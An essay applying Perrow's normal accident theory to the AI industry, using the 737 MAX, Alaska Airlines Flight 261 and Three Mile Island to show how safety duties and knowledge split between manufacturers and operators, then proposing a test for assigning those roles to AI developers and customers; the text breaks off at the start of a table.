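# Manufacturers and operators in judging how accident-prone the AI industry is

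## Perrow's theory of accidents and the people it calls operators

Normal accident theory is a sociological explanation of serious accidents in high-risk technologies such as nuclear power, chemical production, aviation and shipping. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He published it in 1984 in *Normal Accidents*, which he enlarged in 1999. The theory deals with both the technical make-up of a system and the industry around it. Perrow thought that the way shipping was organised produced errors, while the way air transport was organised helped to prevent them.

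Judging the artificial intelligence industry in the same way requires knowing who plays which role in it. In aviation the roles are easy to tell apart. Boeing designs and builds airliners, and an airline buys them, employs the pilots and flies the passengers. If an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act on computers without step-by-step instructions, deletes a hospital's records, the company that trained the model might be in Boeing's position, the airline's, or both. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, is clearly a manufacturer because it designs and builds the model. It also runs the model on computers it controls, both for its own staff (internal deployment) and for deployers, the organisations that use the model in their own business or product. Users give the agent its tasks and rely on what it produces. Perrow's complaints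 about shipping apply to different parties depending on how one assigns these roles.

### Complexity, coupling and two kinds of accident

Perrow assumes that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. He sorts the things that can fail into six categories: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. Designers expect single failures and install back-ups and alarms against them, but they cannot plan for two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for a system's tendency to produce such interactions, and he treats it as a property of the whole system, "not a part or an operator".

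Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, in which one step follows another in the planned order or any unplanned connection is easy to see. A crane driver who sees a cable give way above a boiler knows what will happen next. Complex interactions are unplanned, or were planned but occur so seldom that staff have forgotten them. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists conditions that produce them, including parts that stand close together, components that serve several subsystems at once, feedback loops, indirect information and a poor understanding of the process. A chemical plant that feeds waste heat from one stage back into an earlier one has many complex interactions, while an assembly line has few. The distinction has little to do with technical sophistication, since Perrow counts the manufacture of fighter aircraft as linear and a university as complex. It is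 also a matter of degree, because linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems.

A tightly coupled system has little time or slack. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to make the product, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or people. Designers have to build in any buffers in advance. In a loosely coupled system, staff can improvise, as a university does when it finds a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so when part of it fails, everyone can understand why but may be unable to stop it.

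Perrow expects system accidents, which he also calls normal accidents, where both properties are present. In these accidents, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, the people at the controls cannot tell what is happening for some critical period, and the trouble spreads before they can contain it. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system rather than to frequency, since such accidents are rare. In a component failure accident, a part, a procedure or a person fails and the consequences follow a foreseeable path. Perrow considers these accidents vastly more common, and preventable. He counts the Challenger shuttle disaster, the gas release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill among them, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes.

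The line between the two kinds of accident is less firm than it looks. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a case study from aviation, notes in passing that one can count the interface between two parts as a part itself. A bad interaction then becomes the failure of an interface, and one can ask who designed it. The structural half of the theory still has some empirical support. Perrow points to work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and found that both were related to accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is among those who reject Perrow's categories.

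Perrow charted industries by their complexity and coupling. He placed aircraft with nuclear plants, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Marine transport and the airways (the system of routes, traffic control and airports) are both among the linear, tightly coupled systems. Complexity and coupling therefore cannot explain why he thought so much worse of shipping than of flying. If anything, the chart implies that the aeroplane is the more dangerous machine. The explanation has to come from how people have organised the two industries.

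### Why shipping and air transport came out differently

Perrow called shipping an error-inducing system, meaning that the way the industry is organised produces errors and defeats attempts to reduce them. The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* summarises his reasons: economic pressure on the captain, an authoritarian command structure on board that does not suit interdependent work, the structure of the industry and of marine insurance, and the difficulties of national and international regulation. Hetherington and colleagues (2006) give nearly the same list in a review of research on safety at sea. Perrow called air transport error-avoiding because the industry gives its members reasons and means to prevent errors. Both labels are qualitative judgements. One can draw eight features from this account and from what Perrow writes elsewhere about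 victims, equipment, reporting and investigations.

The loss of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 illustrates the first of them, production pressure. British Petroleum's agent had told the captain, whom Perrow describes as experienced and meticulous, that if he missed high water at Milford Haven in Wales he would have to wait five days for the next suitable tide. The captain also needed about four hours in calm water beforehand to pump oil between tanks, which would reduce the ship's draught by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a passage through the Scilly Islands. He went through at full speed, met fishing boats, could not make his last turn when he wanted to, and overshot the channel. When he ordered the wheel hard left, nothing happened because he had forgotten to take the steering off automatic. He switched to manual too late, and about 100,000 tons of oil spilled into the sea.

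The hurry in this case brought the ship closer to rocks and fishing boats and used up the slack that might have let the captain recover. In Perrow's terms, it moved a mostly linear system towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of the chart. Aviation has such pressure too. In the 1999 edition, Perrow conceded that air traffic controllers judged themselves by how well they used scarce landing slots, with safety as a constraint on that aim.

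The master has the last word on a ship's bridge and is presumed right in both language and custom. A junior officer who sees a danger has no recognised way to report it upward. In port approaches, a local pilot gives the steering orders while the master keeps legal command, and even an order to change engine speed may have to pass through three people before it reaches the engineer. The National Academies committee that described these arrangements says it examined no empirical research on upward communication, so its view on that point is expert opinion. It also found the same loss of teamwork in accidents involving airline crews. Aviation had a form of training to counter it, called cockpit resource management, and shipping's newer "bridge team" courses are similar.

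Shipowners can to some extent choose their regulator, because each ship is governed by the law of the country whose flag it flies. Stricter rules cost owners money. Around 1990, American ships carried crews of 20 to 30, while crews in western Europe, Scandinavia and Japan had shrunk to between 9 and 14. American rules did not allow cuts that deep, which the committee regarded as a competitive disadvantage. Nobody had shown whether smaller crews led to more collisions.

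Insurance should make shipping safer, since insurers who pay for wrecks have a reason to demand safe ships. Perrow grants that they used to do so. He later illustrates how this incentive fails with an example from outside shipping. A large reinsurance company, which insured other insurers, found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It hired more traders, employed fewer property inspectors and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up risky properties. The public suffered the additional fires and explosions, which is why Perrow speaks of the "socialization of risk".

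Liability also fails if the official account of an accident protects the owner. Leo Tasca, a graduate student of Perrow's, studied four collisions between ships and stationary objects, comparing the findings of the US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board with evidence from later lawsuits. In all four, the official finding left out the factors that would have made the shipowner liable, and the claimants won in court. Four litigated cases are a small, selected sample, but Perrow found them conclusive. He had used one of the official reports himself. He suspected that investigators favoured the owners because unions were weak or absent, shippers were fragmented and the Coast Guard was in decline, which left no strong party to oppose the owners. He expected less of this favouritism in the safety board's air branch.

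Mariners in the forum discussion *Why Ships Keep Crashing* have collected Perrow's contrast between air transport and shipping. Air transport has a pilots' union, members of Congress who fly, identifiable victims and culprits, easy access to the courts, and customers who can decide not to travel. At sea, the identifiable victims are people of low status with weak organisations or none, while the victims of spills are anonymous and feel the effects late. One mariner objects that this description of air transport fits only the large American passenger airlines, and that some freight pilots fly aeroplanes as badly in need of repair as any tug. This is a good objection, and it suggests that an industry earns the label because of its customers and workforce, so the same technology can earn a different label in another line of business.

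Perrow thought that safety equipment at sea tended to raise output without reducing the harm to society. An owner whose ship has radar can expect the master to keep up speed in fog, so the benefit is a faster voyage. Perrow describes a similar effect in skiing, where better equipment and smoother slopes attracted novices, who ran into the experienced skiers.

Aviation also had a better way to learn from harmless mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and a message from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of that hazard through its reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. The Federal Aviation Administration had tried a national scheme in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers would not support it. The Air Safety Reporting System of 1975 succeeded because NASA supervised it, an outside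 contractor handled the reports, and people who reported had immunity except in extreme cases. It received over 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wished nuclear power and shipping had the same kind of system.

None of these verdicts holds for all times and places. Perrow notes that in 1996 about 16 percent of the world's air carriers had 70 percent of the accidents, and that the accident rate in Africa was 26 times the American rate. In shipping, incident rates among oil tankers fell over the decades before 2003 and then probably rose slightly, according to *What's Behind Human Error?*, a paper from the Nautical Institute.

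### Operators, designers and blame

The eighth feature is the habit of blaming the crew. Perrow uses "operators" to mean the people at the lowest level of a system, who run it while it is working. He includes control-room staff, and also airline pilots and the officers on a ship's bridge, however senior. Aviation uses the word differently. When the Flight Safety Foundation writes of "safe" operators, it means airlines with low accident rates. A comparison between industries needs to treat the crew and the organisation that runs the system through them as one operator, because a captain works to a timetable and rules that others set. This stretches Perrow's usage somewhat, but it keeps his main distinction, since shipyards and aircraft builders still don't count as operators.

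Estimates of the share of accidents that involve human error are high. The National Academies, writing on medical error, cite Perrow's own estimate of 60 to 80 percent, and add that finding human error is not the same as assigning blame. NASA's *Intervention Strategies* cites a 1987 study by Les Lautman and Peter Gallimore that attributed about 70 percent of jet airliner hull losses to the crew. Both men worked for Boeing, so the figure is a manufacturer's count of mistakes by other companies' employees. It may still be right, but Perrow's argument gives a reason to examine such counts closely.

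Perrow's argument is partly about interests. If the operators were at fault, the company needs better training or new operators. If the design or the working conditions were at fault, it needs an overhaul, which costs far more. Hindsight also makes operators look at fault. The crew met misleading signals, formed a picture that made sense of them and acted sensibly on it; only the outcome revealed that the picture was wrong. Perrow concluded of Three Mile Island that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", a line repeated in a post on *High-reliability organizations*. He also criticizes how accidents are investigated. When investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody examines the plants that had both and ran without trouble.

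Crews do sometimes make mistakes, as the captain of the Torrey Canyon did when he forgot the switch. In 1990 James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished such mistakes from the conditions behind them. He called the first kind active failures, which have immediate effects and usually come from front-line staff. Latent failures are earlier decisions, mostly by designers, managers and maintenance staff, whose effects stay hidden until a later event brings them out. One can infer from these definitions that forgetting the switch was an active failure, and that a steering control that lets a sailor turn the wheel without effect would count as a latent failure, as would a loading plan that requires hours of pumping outside the port. Reason thought the slow accumulation of latent failures was the greater danger in technologies with many safeguards, partly because the safeguards make the system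 harder to understand for the people who control it.

Perrow does discuss designers and manufacturers. Design is the first of his six headings. He blames the American power industry for taking a reactor type from the nuclear navy, where it was smaller and safer, and scaling it up to save money. He cites Ford's decision not to buffer the fuel tank of the Pinto, and General Motors' refusal to fit a $15 stabilising bar to the Corvair, as examples of firms imposing risks on others for profit. But these are separate episodes. He lists features for judging shipping but gives no such list for an industry of manufacturers, and in *Accidents, Normal* he writes that only an occasional thorough investigation moves the blame up to management and design.

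Perrow also sorts the people who get hurt by their distance from the controls. First-party victims are the operators. Second-party victims are other staff and users, such as a ship's passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. The number of victims rises steeply from the first class to the fourth, while compensation shrinks and the risks become less well known. Perrow thinks the risks to operators may be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations least of all.

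The classes matter for incentives too. A pilot is aboard the aircraft and so has a personal reason to fly safely. The National Academies observe that in health care the harm falls on the patient and only rarely on the professional or the organisation, and that it affects one patient at a time, so few people notice. Engineers who run an AI agent from an office are more like doctors than pilots in this respect. Perrow did not make that comparison, but if it holds, the developer's staff lack a motive for care that airline crews have.

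### One firm in every role

In shipping and aviation, Perrow's two transport industries, the builder and the operator are usually separate firms. A shipyard does not employ the ship's captain, and Boeing does not employ an airline's pilots. In aviation, certification rules reinforce this division. Perrow could therefore judge how companies run ships while saying little about the shipyards.

Perrow's closest example of designers and operators working in a single hierarchy is Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space. Designers planned the rocket, the capsule and the ground control system, and controllers ran the monitoring that the designers had created. The astronaut could steady the capsule with its thrusters and press an abort button, but do little else. Perrow used the case to ask why anyone should keep operators in a risky system if machines can do the work.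 But outside contractors supplied much of Mercury's hardware, and the programme had no customers who took the capsule away and flew it themselves.

A frontier developer designs the system, runs it and sells its use to others. Perrow offers no rule for judging such a firm. One could judge it as a whole or separately in each role, and count either its own engineers or its customers' staff as the operators. His chart does not settle the matter either. It puts research and development firms in the cell for complex but loosely coupled systems, so a developer's laboratory may belong there and the agent it runs for thousands of customers in another cell. Perrow also came to think that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one aeroplane, better than the looser networks that connect them.

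When firms decide for themselves which accidents count as theirs, their safety records can be misleading. American petrochemical companies gave their most dangerous maintenance work to small contractors, whose workers were less experienced and worse paid. The companies then reported very low accident rates for their own employees, because the contractors' deaths were counted in a separate category. An AI developer could get a clean record the same way by attributing every accident on a customer's premises to the customer. But if it accepted responsibility for everything its models did, it would also take on mistakes made by the customer's staff.

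## How aviation and nuclear power divide duties between manufacturers and operators

American aviation law gives companies little choice about which accidents count as theirs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues separate approvals for designing an airliner, building it and running an airline, and each approval carries its own duties. At the time of Three Mile Island, most of the legal burden in American nuclear power fell on the utility that ran the plant. Both industries have had accidents in which the manufacturer and the operator each had part of the knowledge needed to prevent them.

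### Who does what in aviation

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which the FAA grants once the company shows that its design meets the airworthiness rules. A company that modifies an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate instead of seeking a new one. A production certificate then lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design under a quality system that the FAA oversees. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

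An airline also needs its own operating certificate before it can carry passengers, and it has to satisfy the FAA that it has competent managers, adequate manuals, trained crews and a maintenance programme. Its pilots need a type rating, a qualification for the particular type of airliner they fly. Closely related models can share a rating, and pilots who move between them take only "differences training". An FAA panel called the Flight Standardization Board decides how much they need. At Level A they read training material, at Level B they also take computer-based lessons, and higher levels involve training devices or simulators. Simulator time costs airlines money, so a manufacturer can sell a new model more easily if pilots need little of it.

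Manufacturers, airlines and the FAA work out maintenance requirements together. *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the procedure. An industry committee with an FAA chair directs working groups of manufacturers and airlines. They draft the minimum maintenance for a new aircraft type, and the FAA approves it. The manufacturer then turns the result into planning documents and task cards. Each airline uses these to write its own programme, supervised by its assigned FAA inspector, and must keep checking whether the programme works. Only some later changes need the FAA's approval. Alaska Airlines, for example, could lengthen its periodic checks by up to 10 percent without that approval, provided it had data to show the FAA on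 request.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. According to the FAA's *Continued Operational Safety*, it must supply owners with maintenance instructions and any changes to them. It must also report failures and defects to the FAA. The rule, quoted in training material from ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, covers any failure, malfunction or defect that the manufacturer "determines has resulted in" one of a list of occurrences. The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), includes the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument during the same flight.

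The words "that it determines" give the manufacturer some discretion. The manufacturer also doesn't have to report a failure if it determines that improper maintenance or use was the cause, an exception that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the duty to report by blaming the operator, which gives some legal support to Perrow's point about interests. Airlines also have to report serious mechanical problems, so the FAA may still learn of the failure. But defect reports go to the FAA rather than to other airlines, and someone at the FAA has to turn them into instructions.

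The FAA deals with design problems mainly through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. A manufacturer's service bulletin is generally only advice until the FAA makes it compulsory. Crews can also report problems through the NASA system that Perrow admired. It gives pilots immunity for unintentional violations they report within ten days, and NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. But pilots can report only what they notice, so if the manual omits a function of the aircraft, they can describe it only as behaviour they cannot explain.

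National regulators have the power to ground an aircraft type. The FAA can ground it for American airlines and in American territory, and other countries' authorities can do the same for theirs. An airline can stop flying its own aircraft, and a captain can refuse a particular flight. A manufacturer can recommend that its customers stop flying the type, but it cannot order them to.

### The 737 MAX

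Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The crashes led to an 18-month congressional investigation and to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in a prosecutorial tone, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's internal emails and the FAA's analyses.

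Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled with its nose high. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A single faulty sensor could set it off. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep it up.

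The pilots had no way of knowing that they were fighting MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. In January 2017 Boeing also got the FAA panel that sets pilot training to remove MCAS from its report. Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing had wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines could save on training. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing maintained that the omission had broken no rule, and the FAA's draft review also found no violation. If so, the rules allowed a manufacturer to omit from the flight crew manual a function that could move the aircraft's controls.

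Boeing had also made an assumption about how pilots would react. FAA guidance allows four seconds for a pilot to recognise and respond to a stabilizer that moves by itself. In late 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the test between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing could find no record that anyone had told the FAA. The test showed that a professional pilot working for the manufacturer could fail to respond in time, though a test of one pilot cannot show how often airline crews would.

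The assumption mattered because Boeing was counting on pilots to be the back-up, which in effect gave operators a safety duty that Boeing had not told them about. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single component, since the trained pilot was also part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

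The FAA first responded on 7 November 2018 with an emergency directive that told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and listed nine possible warning signs. The directive did not mention MCAS, because the FAA had deleted the only reference to it from the draft. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the deletion, arguing that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that an MCAS failure produced different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so pilots who did not know about MCAS would take longer to diagnose it. Boeing described MCAS to its customers three days after the directive, once many of them had asked for information.

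In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. The FAA assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee describes the estimate as a forecast of one crash every two years and asks why the FAA let the aircraft fly.

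The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and only a small part of the eventual fleet was in service. Spreading 15 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years gives one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have accumulated about 225 aircraft-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly one in forty. This may be why some officials thought it tolerable to wait. But the result depends on the share of pilots who would fail to cope, and the simulator test was evidence about that share. If it was one in ten, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of another crash would be nearer one in four.

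By 12 March, two days after the second crash, regulators in at least ten countries, including China, Britain and Australia, had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and told them that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed the wing flaps were up, the only position in which MCAS could operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, citing the new physical evidence and better satellite data. The FAA had the authority to stop the flights, but some of the evidence it was waiting for came from Boeing.

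### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. The aircraft's horizontal stabilizer is moved by a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that turns inside a nut. The nut's threads had worn away until it no longer gripped the rod, and the aircraft had no backup for the nut. The NTSB attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication by the airline.

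Douglas, the original manufacturer, first specified a short interval between lubrications. Douglas later became McDonnell Douglas and then part of Boeing. Over 36 years, the interval changed as follows.

| Date | Who set the interval | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Douglas, in a design document | 300 to 350 |
| First maintenance planning documents | Douglas | 600 to 900 |
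| 1985 | Alaska Airlines | 700 |
| 1987 | Alaska Airlines | 500 |
| 1988 | Alaska Airlines | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Alaska Airlines | 1,200 |
| 1994 | Alaska Airlines | 1,600 |
| 1996 | McDonnell Douglas, after a joint review | 3,600 |
| 1996 | Alaska Airlines | about 2,550 (8 months) |
| 2000, after the crash | FAA, by directive | 650 |

By 1996 the airline's interval was more than seven times as long as the 1964 document allowed, but still shorter than the manufacturer's then-current recommendation. The airline showed that recommendation to its FAA inspector, who accepted the longer interval. The recommendation had come from a review by manufacturers, airlines and the FAA, who lengthened the intervals for a large package of checks without analysing each task in it. Nobody in that review considered the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know that the interval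 had changed. The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had given for extending the interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

Each party could point to someone else's approval. But not all airlines had extended the lubrication interval so far, and some lubricated the jackscrew every 500 hours, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Alaska Airlines was also the only American carrier that set its interval by calendar time alone, with no limit on flight hours. Because wear depends on use, the safety margin shrank whenever the airline flew its aircraft more each month.

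The longer interval was only part of the reason the nut wore out. The rest of the airline's fleet had mostly managed on the eight-month schedule, and the crashed aircraft's last scheduled lubrication was only four months before the accident. The NTSB concluded that a mechanic had missed that lubrication or done it badly, and that this had happened at least once before. The mechanic responsible for the last lubrication thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimated four and a half. He also had to work through openings so small that a hand blocked the view. In Reason's terms, the missed or poor lubrication was an active failure, and the long interval was a latent failure that left the aircraft less able to survive it.

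A regular inspection, in which mechanics measured how far the nut moved against the screw, might have caught the wear. The manufacturer recommended it at least every 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours, but Alaska Airlines had extended the interval to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, after showing the FAA maintenance records from five aircraft. Mechanics last took the measurement in September 1997, and the next was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, mechanics would have measured the wear again at least 1,800 flight hours before the accident. Because the airline waited longer between inspections than the manufacturer advised, the responsibility was mostly its own and the FAA's.

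A change of grease in 1997 shows how a manufacturer and an operator can both be involved in a decision without either taking full responsibility for it. The airline wanted to use a different product on the jackscrew. McDonnell Douglas replied that it had "no technical objection", but that it had not finished its tests and the airline would have to watch for problems. It never finished them. The airline made the change without the internal approvals it required, and the FAA inspector later said he did not know that anyone had noticed. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear, so the procedural failure happened to do no harm.

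After the crash, Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* to the investigators attributed the loss of the threads to inadequate lubrication and the airline's extended inspection interval. Both points were correct, but they placed the cause entirely with the airline. The NTSB criticised the airline too, along with the FAA for approving its extended intervals and the joint process by which manufacturers revised their own intervals. It also recommended a fail-safe mechanism for the jackscrew. At the public meeting, its acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said that the FAA had "failed miserably" (The Seattle Times, *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*, 2002).

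Several of the NTSB's recommendations addressed how the parties had made decisions together. It asked the FAA to demand technical data for every change to a critical task, instead of accepting changes to a whole package of tasks. An airline would need agreement from both its own FAA inspector and the FAA office that certifies designs. New maintenance intervals would have to account for the original designers' assumptions and include a safety margin in case a mechanic missed a task.

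### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

In the 1970s, the American nuclear regulator licensed each plant separately, and the utility held the operating licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licensed each control-room operator. Babcock & Wilcox supplied Three Mile Island's reactor and the equipment around it, and trained operators, but the utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran the plant and was responsible for it.

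The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 involved a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The valve should open when the pressure gets too high and then close. If it sticks open, cooling water escapes, yet the water level in the pressurizer can rise. Operators who watch that level may think the system has too much water when it is running short. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated.

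Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The valve stuck open, the level rose, and the operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Conditions at the plant were favourable, and no serious accident followed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, recounts that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum about the mistake 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident. He warned that it could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. Before the accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

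The supplier was not the only one at fault. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had also disregarded earlier warnings, and that some of the plant's procedures could confuse its operators. Managers and engineers at the plant also had trouble understanding the accident, even after supervisors took charge. But the operators did not know that another crew had recently misread the same signs, which was the most useful information anyone had about their situation.

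This history is a problem for Perrow because nobody is supposed to have anticipated a system accident, yet an engineer at the reactor's supplier had anticipated a crucial part of this one. Perrow's defenders can reply that warnings are easy to pick out after an accident, and that the stuck valve was only one of several failures that morning, since closed valves had also cut off a back-up water supply and an indicator light had misled the crew. These replies have some force, but the accident still looks less like an unavoidable product of complexity when we consider what the people who built the reactor had anticipated, as well as those in the control room.

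### Failures in the link

Some of the failures in these cases clearly belong to one party. Boeing chose to let a single sensor trigger MCAS, and an Alaska Airlines mechanic failed to grease the jackscrew properly. Other failures are harder to assign to one party. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger, but no useful warning reached the Metropolitan Edison operators who needed it. One can call this a failure in the link between manufacturer and operator, which happens when one doesn't pass on knowledge the other needs, or when they make a decision together that neither has examined as a whole.

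The category is not one of Perrow's, and it does not excuse either company. Boeing is still to blame for leaving MCAS out of the manual. Such failures are separated from the rest because improving one organisation may not cure them. More skilful pilots would still have had a manual that left out MCAS. Alaska Airlines could have followed the manufacturer's lubrication schedule exactly and greased the jackscrew even less often than it did. An assessment that scores the manufacturer and the operator separately could miss both problems.

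Separate certificates help because each company has to answer to the regulator for its own work. An airline cannot excuse poor maintenance by pointing to the aircraft's type certificate, and a manufacturer cannot use an airline's good record to get a bad design approved. The separation is weaker where the regulator relies on the company it regulates. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, and during the MAX programme the vice president responsible for safety at Boeing's airliner division also led the unit that did this work. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

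A duty to pass on information is more directly useful against failures in the link between manufacturers and operators, but how useful depends on the details of the duty. Aviation's rules work well for reporting hardware defects to the regulator and getting maintenance instructions to owners. They worked less well for a function that performed as designed until its sensor failed, and for the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds. Operators also have to pass information back to designers. The engineers who designed the jackscrew could have objected to a 3,600-hour interval only if someone had told them about it.

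Independent investigators can examine the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator together, which none of the three is well placed to do. American law directs the NTSB to evaluate the government agencies responsible for safety, and bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. The NTSB can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on the FAA. Its findings on Alaska 261 still fit Perrow's expectation that its air branch would favour owners less than marine investigators did. By contrast, when the FAA's own Boeing office drafted a review of MCAS in early 2019, a month before the second aircraft crashed, it found room for improvement but nothing that required correction.

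Putting the manufacturer and the operator in one company would not necessarily ensure that safety information passes between them. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the House Transportation Committee that he had not known of the ten-second simulator test until he prepared for his interview in 2020, although it was in his company's documents. The warning about Davis-Besse stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox before it could reach any customer. An AI developer that runs its own models can lose information between departments in the same way, and it also has to decide what to tell the customers who use those models.

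## Deciding who is the manufacturer and who is the operator of an AI system

An airline takes delivery of an aircraft and then flies it, but most customers of a frontier AI developer never receive the model. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and receive the model's output. No handover marks where the manufacturer's work ends and the operator's begins. Other arrangements do have a handover, for example when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The same company can therefore be both manufacturer and operator in one part of its business and only a manufacturer in another, so each arrangement has to be assessed separately.

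### Four questions

Perrow rarely had to work out who the operators were, because ships and control rooms have crews. Each question in the following test draws on his theory, but the test itself is not his. The test applies to one system doing one kind of work.

1. Who runs the process when it can fail?
2. Who can see what state it is in?
3. Who can stop it?
4. Who can change it?

The first question identifies the operators in Perrow's sense. A pilot both flies the aircraft and carries its passengers to their destination, but with AI, one party can run the machine while another uses it to do the job. A developer may run the model on its computers while a customer decides what the model should do, connects it to a database and acts on the output. One then has to ask separately who runs the model and who runs the task.

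Indirect information about a process is one of Perrow's conditions for complex interactions. If a developer sees only the text that enters and leaves its model, and the customer sees only what happens to the database, each has indirect information about the other's half of the process. Complete records would not fully solve this problem, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This fits another of Perrow's conditions, a poor understanding of the process.

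The power to stop a process matters because of coupling. When trouble spreads quickly, that power helps only if whoever holds it learns of the trouble in time, as the FAA's delay over the 737 MAX showed.

People with the power to change a system can remove a latent failure, while others can only work around it. With AI, the developer and the customer often each have part of this power. The developer can retrain the model, and the customer can rewrite its instructions or take away its access to a tool.

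The operator is the party that runs a process, sees its state and can stop it, and the manufacturer is the party that can change the design. One company can be both. If several parties share these abilities, each is an operator or manufacturer for its own part. The boundary between them needs a separate assessment because knowledge can get lost there, as it did between Babcock & Wilcox and the utilities that ran its reactors.

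The questions are about what a party can do. If they were about what it does, a developer could stop being an operator by leaving its logs unread, much as petrochemical companies improved their safety records by counting contractors' deaths elsewhere. How well a company uses its abilities matters when judging its performance, after deciding its role. But a contract or a privacy law can take an ability away. A developer that has promised not to keep a customer's data can see less of what its system does, so someone else has to monitor the rest.

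Under the test, an AI agent counts as part of the system, and only people and organisations can be manufacturers or operators. An agent could be called an operator, since it chooses each step as a pilot would and its wrong commands resemble active failures. But Perrow's operators are people with employers, working conditions and sometimes unions, and his argument about blame depends on that. Calling the agent the operator would also end the inquiry before it reached the people Perrow wanted investigators to examine, those who designed the system and set its working conditions.

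### Six arrangements

The table applies the test to six ways of using a frontier model. It describes typical cases, and individual contracts can change the answers.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Who can see its state | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs and internal research agents | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Manufacturer and operator |
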